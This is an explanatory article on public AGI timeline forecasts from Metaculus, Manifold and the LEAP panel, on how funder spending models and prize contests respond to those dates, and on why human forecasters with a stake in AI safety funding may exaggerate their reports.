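# Public AGI forecasts and AI safety funding: incentives, gaming and feedback

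## What a public AGI forecast is and how it is made

Several websites and research groups publish running estimates of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. AI safety funders can use these estimates to decide how much to spend and how soon, which gives people who want to influence that spending a reason to try to shift the estimates. A funder could then mistake an estimate that reflects what those people want for a real forecast.

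Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. This definition is too loose for scoring forecasts, so each forecast question has its own test for AGI, and the tests differ a great deal. In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. For example, someone might put 10% on the next two years, 40% on the eight years after that, and the rest on later or never. A short timeline has much of its probability on dates in the near future.

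AI safety funding comes from a fairly small set of donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which also pays for some of the forecasting. Its funds come mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two smaller funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mostly by Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects.

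### Four kinds of source

Metaculus is a forecasting platform without betting, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone can sign up and submit probabilities, which the site combines. Once the outcome is known, each user gets a score that goes into a lasting track record. The company insists that it does not run a prediction market, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* contrasts Metaculus with Kalshi.

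In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 40 cents, traders collectively treat the event as 40% likely. Anyone who thinks that is too low can buy, which pushes the price up. Manifold uses play money and lets users create their own markets, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money.

Polymarket and Kalshi trade yes/no contracts, as the comparison site OddsReference notes, while Metaculus also collects full probability distributions. Yes/no contracts can forecast a date if there is one for each year. A Manifold user called RemNi created such a set for AGI, using a definition that *Forecasting AGI* quotes: a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". On 26 June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on both Manifold and Metaculus, listed AGI before 2028 at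 32%, before 2030 at 55% and before 2035 at 72%, which would put the 50% point in 2029. Probabilities from separate contracts are not always consistent. The same timeline listed AGI before 2039 at 80% but before 2040 at 78%, and on a single definition these can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, instead recruits a panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute puts questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions) and members of the public answer the same questions as separate groups. An outsider cannot simply join the panel to shift its median, but the result depends on whom the institute invited.

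AI forecasting systems may become a fifth kind of source. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to less traditional ones.

### From many timelines to one date

On Metaculus, a forecaster answers a date question with a probability curve over the possible dates. The curve stands until the forecaster updates it. Metaculus pools the curves, giving recent ones more weight, and calls the result the community prediction. The published date is the median of the pooled curve, the date with half the probability on either side.

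If three equally weighted forecasters put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the average is 45%, so the combined median falls after 2030. If the third forecaster last updated a year ago and now has only half the weight, the average becomes (80 + 50 + 2.5) / 2.5 = 53%. The median then falls before the end of 2030, although nobody has changed their forecast. (The weights are invented.)

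A median suits AGI questions because their distributions have very long tails. One commenter in the discussion of *Metaculus and medians* uses an AGI question as an example of where an average would be silly. In February 2025, the crowd on Metaculus's main AGI question gave a 1.7% chance to a date after 2199. That 1.7% would add about three years to a mean but barely changes the median. Metaculus also shows a range covering the middle half of the probability, with a quarter falling earlier and a quarter later.

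To encourage honest answers, Metaculus uses a proper scoring rule, under which a person who cares only about the score does best by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which you think an event has an 80% chance. If you say 80%, you score +68 if it happens and −132 if it does not, so you expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. If you say 90%, the two scores become +85 and −232, and your expected score drops to about +21. Exaggerating gains you 17 points if the event happens but loses you 100 if it does not. Under a naive rule, your score would be the probability you gave to what happened. Someone who believes 80% would then expect 0.68 from saying 80% and 0.80 from saying 100%, so forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate.

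However, an AGI question offers forecasters little reward. Metaculus averages a score over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero, because otherwise people could gain points by predicting "yes" early and "no" late. Its main AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If it resolved in April 2030, forecasters could earn points for fewer than ten of those 179 years. Taken literally, the rule would give even a superb forecaster only about 5% of the score that the same forecasts would earn on a question that ran its full term.

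### The two Metaculus questions

Journalists and funders who cite "the Metaculus AGI date" may mean either of two questions. The older one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, dates from January 2020 and requires a single unified system to pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people;
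- score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

None of the listed tasks is physical, and hardly any resemble a job. It is also odd that a date people take so seriously depends on the Atari test, which AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt.

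Barnett (2020) set a harder test in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and Manifold's market of the same name copies its criteria in full. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges trying to unmask it can send text, images and audio. It must direct a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject, and it must solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The system must also be unified, not a bundle of specialised programs, so it should be able to explain its own exam answers or report on its progress while it builds the car. The question resolves on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or the vote of a small committee.

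Barnett's criteria don't consider cost or require sustained performance, since one successful conversation and one assembled car are enough. They also don't require the system to learn an unfamiliar occupation. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still pass. The market put 76% on "too weak", but so few people traded in it that the figure is little more than anecdotal. Separately, some critics say that many forecasters answer a looser question than the written one.

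The medians have moved a good deal in the past two years. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028 for the weak question (middle half November 2026 to March 2032) and February 2033 for the general one (middle half March 2029 to June 2041). In a second reading, probably from 26 July, the medians were 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) and 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036). Records conflict on whether this reading dates from 26 July or 26 October, but July fits better because by late October the weak question's lower quartile would have been a month in the past. In early December 2026, the general question's median was 15 April 2030.

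The median on the general question, which has about 1,900 forecasters, moved more than two years earlier over a summer. It had been at a similar date in February 2025, when it stood at 4 April 2030, but had moved out to October 2033 by the following autumn before coming back. For the weak question, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had predicted in early 2020. That month passed without the question resolving.

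### LEAP's later date

The recruited panel gives a very different picture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same post gives a different wording, about beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

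Panelists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050. If the agreement happens, they put a 25% chance on it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance on it coming after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047.

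People who quote "2050" usually leave out the condition that there is agreed AGI this century. If there is a 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century, the overall chance of agreement reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is rough, since medians taken across different people do not combine exactly, but a funder comparing a LEAP figure with a Metaculus median should start nearer to 2057 than to 2050.

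The indirect wording has caused trouble before. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger, titotal, showed that an earlier question had confused a forecast of what panelists would say with a forecast of what would happen. The institute revised both the report and the post.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Test | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
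| Metaculus, weak question | probably July 2026 | Four tests, none physical | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general question | December 2026 | Adversarial conversation, model car, exams, code | April 2030 |
| Manifold, copy of the general question | April 2026 | Same as above | 2036 (a mean) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, with a cost cap | 2047, if before 2100 |
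| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Different tests or different people

Some of the gap between 2030 and 2050 is due to timing. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, before the Metaculus forecast shifted in the summer, so the fair comparison is with the earlier Metaculus date of February 2033, which still leaves a gap of 17 years.

Wording alone can produce a gap of that size. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers using two descriptions of advanced AI. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* reports that the researchers gave an even chance of machines able to do any human task by 2047, but of machines able to do any occupation only by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. LEAP's test is built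 around occupations, adds a cost limit, and requires a majority of the panel to agree that a system has met it, all of which push the date later. However, LEAP requires no physical work, while Barnett's question requires a robot, and this difference makes LEAP's date earlier relative to Barnett's.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The best evidence is a four-month tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that one question used nearly the same tests as Barnett's but replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The 30-odd superforecasters who answered it gave a median of 2060, and about two dozen experts gave a median of 2046. On the day the tournament closed, the forecast on Metaculus's general question was 2040. The superforecasters' median was 20 years later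 than the Metaculus crowd's forecast, even though their test was, if anything, easier because it didn't require a robot.

The same tournament shows that wording affects superforecasters' answers. In a survey afterwards, 78 of them gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when AGI meant cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound economic change. Under the exam-style definition, they had given a 50% chance by 2060. The survey did not reward accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is too large to be explained by carelessness.

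Either cause could account for the whole 17 years, and the published figures do not show how much each contributes. The demanding definition probably explains more of the gap in 2026. Superforecasters' dates were 14 years later than experts' in 2022 but are three years earlier in LEAP's latest wave, so the difference between the two groups no longer explains much. Individuals still differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

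Careful panels can also underestimate progress, so care alone is not a reason to give a panel's later date more trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better but also underestimated it. In LEAP's eighth wave, for example, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

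## How an AGI date changes what a funder should spend

A donor who has set money aside for AI safety must decide how much to give this year and how much to invest for later. Waiting lets the investments grow and gives the donor time to learn more about what works. However, money still unspent when AGI arrives may be useless, either because a disaster has already happened or because nobody needs donations any more.

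In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) does a simple calculation of how much to give each year from his own charitable fund. He assumes that his money stops mattering once AI transforms the world, and that he wants to give the same amount every year until then. With five years left, he would give 20% of the original sum each year, and with ten years left, 10%. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he applies each rule to half the money, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five.

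The AGI date also affects which projects are worth funding. A training programme or a new institute takes years to produce results, and may achieve nothing if AGI comes first. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* discounts slow projects for this risk, which can make a fast project the better choice even if it would normally rank below a slow one.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

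Cook and Corlouer built a much more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They treat all AI safety donors as one funder, who can spend money on research or influence, or save it. Research covers safety knowledge and the people who produce it. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or policy.

The funder's capital, M, grows at an interest rate r and shrinks by what the funder spends each year on research (a) and influence (b):

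dM/dt = rM − a − b

Cook and Corlouer assume $4 billion in starting capital. Their interest rate starts at 20%, roughly how fast the wealth of effective altruism donors had been growing, and falls towards 8.5%.

Spending builds up stocks of research, R, and influence, I. With Cook's choice of parameters, the stocks change as follows:

dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = b^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

The small exponents on a and b mean strongly diminishing returns. Doubling research spending multiplies the speed of research by only 2^0.3, or 1.23. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, but c(t) falls as other groups compete for the developers' attention, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015. Influence also fades quickly. From this decay alone, about 14% of the influence bought in 2022 would remain in 2030, and about 1% in 2040.

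The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and k sets the curve's steepness. Extra spending achieves little when a funder is badly prepared, far more in the steep middle of the curve, and little again near the top. Cook and Corlouer define "medium" difficulty as a 10% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately, compared with 25% for "easy" and 4% for "hard".

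The last input is the timeline. The user enters two points, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the program fits a probability curve, p(t), through them. It then searches for the spending plan that gives the highest value of

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

This is the chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year, multiplied by the probability that it arrives that year and summed over all years. The final factor is a 2% annual discount, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes. Leftover money does not appear in the formula, so a dollar unspent when AGI arrives is worth nothing. If the median is 2030, half the probability falls within the next eight years, and the funder has to prepare quickly. A median of 2050 lets the funder grow its capital first and avoid buying influence that will have faded by the time it matters.

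### From a date to a budget

Cook and Corlouer report these average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year:

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

(The source gives both figures for the last cell.) The date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder with a hard problem and decades until AGI is on the flat part of the S-curve, and does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

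At medium difficulty, a funder with $4 billion and a median AGI date of 2040 would spend 12% of its money, or $480 million, in a year. If the median moved to 2030, it would spend 30%, or $1.2 billion. Changing this one input by ten years would therefore give grant recipients an extra $720 million in the first year.

Most of that money is brought forward from later years, though. A funder that spends 30% of its capital a year runs it down much faster than one that spends 12%. If both kept their rates constant, the funder spending 12% would be spending more dollars a year than the other after four or five years, whatever the interest rate.

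The dollar amounts are illustrative, because the $4 billion was a guess. Cook and Corlouer took the movement's total wealth, about $32 billion, and assumed that roughly 15% of it was meant for AI risk. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt within weeks. The model also has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it largely leaves out research other people would do anyway. It also assumes that the spending cannot affect when AGI arrives.

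In a later addition, Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly every parameter and looked for a plan that did well across those ranges. The best constant spending rate fell to 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. These rates are still higher than what donors were spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% at most, but far below 30%. A funder who accounts for all this uncertainty has much less reason to rebuild its budget around one date.

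### Why other models give smaller effects

Two months after the original model, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, asked how much a funder gains from having the right date. He considered a funder unsure whether to believe a short timeline, with a median of 2027, or the Metaculus timeline of the day, with a median of 2039. A funder who switched from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other, and changed its spending to match, improved its chance of success by 20% to 40% in relative terms. If its confidence changed by less than ten percentage points, it gained almost nothing, and Cook concludes that such small changes barely affect the best schedule, especially for a funder who starts out undecided. Going from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline also made little difference, even though by Cook's figures it would move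 the funder's overall median from roughly 2031 to 2029.

This only partly reassures a funder worried about somebody nudging a public forecast. Cook measured the funder's chance of success, and two quite different budgets can give almost the same chance. He notes that in the main model a small rise in confidence can sometimes shift the schedule strongly towards early spending. The funder would then gain almost nothing from the change, while its grantees could gain a great deal.

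In Dickens's earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is also higher when AGI is closer, but the rates are much lower. If AGI is expected around 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median AGI date is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first 50 years.

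The models differ mainly in how they value money left over when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer's model treats it as worthless. In Dickens's earlier model, a funder who survives the arrival of AGI can spend it on other good things, so money spent on safety has an alternative use. An earlier draft of that model left this out, and its best plan spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, in some conditions all of it. Dickens's 2026 model again treats leftover money as worthless, and with a median AGI date seven years away, its best plan spends about 20% of the original sum in the first year. Its slightly shorter timeline can hardly explain a spending rate four times as high.

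Another difference is that the funder in Dickens's earlier model sets a budget only once a decade. It doesn't know how much research is needed, and the model treats the total as either enough or not enough. The funder also can't buy influence before competitors make it expensive. Dickens's 2026 model ignores investment returns. One commenter objected that funds that bet on AI had recently made enormous profits. Dickens replied that he generally assumes a real return of 5% a year, and that past profits are a poor guide to future ones.

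People who expect AGI soon now disagree over the assumption about leftover money. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026) responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, who would spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year now and save the rest for a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. It argues that good projects take calendar time, so money spent late cannot replace money spent early. If MacAskill is right, a short timeline could be a reason to save. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, also warn against letting beliefs about timelines determine how people use their resources.

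### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a large philanthropy financed by FTX, published the AGI probabilities behind its budget and offered to pay people who persuaded it to change them. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest for the fund, gave a 20% chance that somebody would develop AGI by January 2043, where AGI meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world as much as that would. He gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it came by 2070, a 15% chance that losing control of it would ruin humanity's future.

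Anyone whose published analysis moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund set similar thresholds of 7% and 35% for the chance of catastrophe, but only a lower threshold, 30%, for the 2100 figure. It also offered $15,000 to $200,000 for useful work that didn't cross a threshold. Beckstead wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". This is the clearest public statement by an AI safety funder that a change in an AGI probability would change its spending.

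Entrants had reason to doubt the judges, who had already spent tens of millions of dollars based on the view that entrants were challenging. So the company Good Judgment was to choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the big prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-range questions, and described them as a lay jury.

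Readers also criticised the prize's incentives. One commenter pointed out that an entrant with evidence on both sides would do best to present only the evidence that pushed towards a threshold, and that two entries pushing in opposite directions might cancel out and win nothing. He proposed paying for each shift in proportion to its size. Another commenter replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a funder, because it changes few decisions and improves each only slightly. Beckstead had accepted in a footnote that the prize might encourage people to disagree with the fund, but he thought this was hard to avoid.

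The 20% was Beckstead's personal estimate, based on reports by researchers, mostly at Open Philanthropy, and on his own judgement. He did not mention Metaculus. On 6 October 2022, while the contest was open, Cook and Corlouer recorded a Metaculus median of 2040. That implies a chance of more than 50% by 2043, already above the fund's upper threshold. The Metaculus test was much easier to pass than replacing all human labour, so both figures could have been reasonable. Still, the fund evidently did not treat a free public forecast above its $500,000 threshold as settling the question.

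FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes, so nobody learned whether the contest would have changed how the fund spent its money.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy took up the idea and promised to accept work posted since 23 September, so that entries written for the Future Fund would not be wasted (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It launched the contest the following March with $225,000 in prizes, and asked about the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070 (Open Philanthropy 2023). Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts.

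The judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the two thresholds at which the Future Fund had said its thinking would change significantly. So people within a single funder disagreed by as much as the shift for which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't aim their essays at one person's beliefs.

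Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Most of the other winners argued that AI was less dangerous than many people feared. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament. Open Philanthropy called the tournament the best recent challenge to its view of AI. Schukraft noted that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays. The announcement doesn't report a change in any judge's probability estimates or in any budget.

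### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the wrong forecasts controlled Open Philanthropy's money. He made this argument in late 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and invited people who had been there to refute it. His main example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain and with evolution, and her median date for its arrival was around 2050. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like hers would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He is not neutral, since MIRI wanted that money, but he took part in the conversations he describes.

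One researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy money agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020 of how far away AGI was. But he said this view had little effect on grants for technical research, because people prefer to act on the possibility that AGI comes soon, when their work can make the most difference. He also remembered a staff member refusing to tell him their views because they didn't want grantees to adapt to them.

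Another commenter pointed to a 2016 essay in which Holden Karnofsky, who led the AI work, wrote that he would not have made AI such a high priority without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky says that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that he spent a lot of time considering what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He now puts the chance at 50% by around 2031, and concedes that his old timelines may count as bad. But he thinks that a funder can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts, and that following the advice of people with shorter timelines would often have led to worse grants.

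Yudkowsky thought that a funder who believes AGI is probably far away but pays for some work just in case will get papers that do more harm than good. He also suspected that outside forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, and complained that its contest had predictably rewarded essays arguing for later dates and lower risk.

The evidence fits poorly with the suspicion that forecasters were trying to please Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report had anticipated billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Forecasters with that motive would have predicted faster progress. When a commenter pointed this out, Yudkowsky partly conceded that the superforecasters might have been honest but wrong.

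The replies are more convincing on how the funder used its forecasts than on whether the forecasts were good. They suggest that the chance of AGI arriving early influenced the grants more than the median forecast did, and Karnofsky's 2016 essay, written at the time, supports this. Most of the other evidence is people's recollections of their own or their colleagues' motives. Both sides were arguing about a report the funder had produced itself, and nobody claimed that the funder had based its grants on Metaculus or a prediction market.

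### What funders say now

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The first reason it gives for the increase is that many experts now think transformative AI may come sooner. The head of the programme writes that her timelines have shortened too, largely because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of AI. She does not cite a forecasting platform. She adds that most of the work would be worth doing even under long timelines, and that the organisation also wants to prepare the field for a wave of new donors.

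Shorter timelines have also affected what the money buys. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff explain that as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into finding founders to start new organisations. This takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications, and they closed one open call for proposals to make room for it. They had plenty of money but too few grantmakers, and said that hiring one fewer usually left millions of dollars idle for another year. The spending models leave out this staffing limit. A funder with too few grantmakers might not be able to go from 12% to 30% even if it fully believed the new date.

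In an earlier appeal, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and was "playing catch-up". The appeal also uses forecasts to persuade other donors to give. It cites experts who predict smarter-than-human AI within a decade, and a survey in which experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI could increase the risk of a man-made epidemic.

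Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has taken an interest in platform forecasts, although it has since closed its Forecasting Fund. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts on 69 resolved questions. The next year it gave Metaculus $2.75 million, hoping for better forecasts in areas relevant to its own work, including AI (*Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*). *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* criticizes most funders outside AI for not adjusting their plans to the possibility of AGI at all.

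No large AI safety funder appears to have said publicly, in 2025 or 2026, that it changed its budget because of a forecasting platform's number, so there is little documented evidence that published dates directly affect grants. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved later by almost three years, while Coefficient Giving doubled its spending and then planned to nearly triple it. That timing counts against a simple link in which funders spend more because the forecast date has moved closer.

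## Why a forecaster who cares about the funding may misreport

Even if no funder has ever changed its budget because of a Metaculus median, a forecaster may believe that one would, and adjust a forecast with the money in mind. The argument that forecasters have a reason to do this needs four premises:

1. Funding responds to the published number.
2. Some forecasters care about the funding.
3. A forecaster's report can move the number.
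4. The reward for accuracy is too weak to deter them.

There is fairly good evidence that funding responds to timelines, but poor evidence that it responds to forecasting platforms. The Future Fund and Coefficient Giving both linked their spending to timelines, but neither relied on a platform's number. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, observe that platforms want their forecasts to be accurate and respected enough to influence real decisions, but this shows only what platforms hope for. Still, the incentive to misreport depends on what the forecaster believes, so someone who wrongly thinks that funders watch the Metaculus date has just as much reason to distort it as if they were right.

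Some forecasters almost certainly care about the funding, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Grants pay the salaries of people who work on AI safety, and some of those people forecast AGI. Others have no money at stake but think that more spending now would make a catastrophe less likely. Still others would rather see donors spend on something else, so they gain from a later forecast date for AGI. If the camps that want more and less safety funding were the same size and equally willing to exaggerate, their distortions would roughly cancel out in an average, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Many people who care about the funding would still refuse to lie about their forecast.

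### How far to exaggerate

Take a yes/no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by a certain year. A forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. Under a quadratic score, also known as a Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let w be how much the forecaster cares about this penalty, and k the benefit they expect from the funding for each unit by which they raise their report. (A full unit is the whole distance from 0 to 1.) Their expected payoff is

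kr − w[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]

The expression in square brackets equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecaster can't change the p(1 − p) part. So they choose r to maximise kr − w(r − p)². The slope of this is k − 2w(r − p), which reaches zero at

r = p + k/(2w)

with a ceiling of 1. For someone who wants a later date, k is negative and the report falls below p, with a floor of 0.

Suppose p = 0.30 and k = 0.05. If w = 1, the best report is 0.325. If the forecaster cares a quarter as much about the score (w = 0.25), the best report is 0.40. At w = 0.1 it is 0.55, and when w is below about 0.036 it is 1 (certainty).

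A small exaggeration barely lowers a forecaster's expected score. With w = 1, a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 31% loses 0.0001 in expected score and gains a benefit of 0.0005. Doubling the exaggeration doubles the benefit but quadruples the loss, so at some point exaggerating further stops being worthwhile. A quadratic score therefore limits how much a forecaster with a stake in the funding will exaggerate, but doesn't make complete honesty their best choice.

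The formula assumes that funding changes smoothly with the report, but some funders act on thresholds, as the Future Fund did with its prizes. A forecaster may gain B if the number reaches a threshold, and their own report may decide whether it does. In that case, they will misreport only if B is larger than w times the squared distance from their belief to the threshold. With B = 0.01 and w = 1, anyone within ten percentage points below the threshold reports the threshold, and everyone else is honest. With the same B and w = 0.25, the range widens to 20 points.

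### Why accuracy counts for little on AGI questions

A forecaster has to wait for the score, but waiting reduces its value only modestly for someone patient. If they discount the future by 10% a year, a reward in April 2030, the current Metaculus median for general AI, keeps about 73% of its value. The value would take more than 14 years to fall to a quarter.

Many forecasters are probably less patient than this. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a platform for questions about technology and security. He was forecasting whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. A "yes" would earn him a lot of points soon, but a "no" would probably take five years, and he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

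This forecaster had a reason to exaggerate without caring at all about antitrust policy. If someone gives weight a to their score when the answer is yes and weight b when it is no, their best report under a quadratic score is

r = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

which equals p only if a and b are the same. Questions about whether AGI will arrive by a given year resemble the antitrust question, because a "yes" can come at any time but a "no" has to wait for the deadline. For an impatient forecaster, this pushes the report up.

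The upheaval that AGI might bring gives forecasters a reason to report a lower chance of it arriving early. If AGI makes money useless or kills the forecaster, points and winnings are worth nothing if an early forecast turns out to be right. Someone who believes the chance is 30%, but would care only half as much about their score in a world with AGI, does best to report 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. So a weak reward for accuracy doesn't always lead to earlier dates, but it does less to restrain a forecaster who wants a particular date for other reasons.

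Betting with real money doesn't get rid of the problem, since a bet on AGI can tie up the money for years. *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, a forum wiki page, notes that using profit as a score discourages people from forecasting long-term questions. A market might then have too few honest traders to correct a distorted price.

Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies a trader who wants only to raise the price, whatever the profit or loss. The formula above, with w = 0, would set this trader's report to 1. In the paper's model, however, the manipulator imitates traders who have received very good news, and varies which news it pretends to have, presumably because other traders would see through a pretence that never changed. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far any one trade can move the price.

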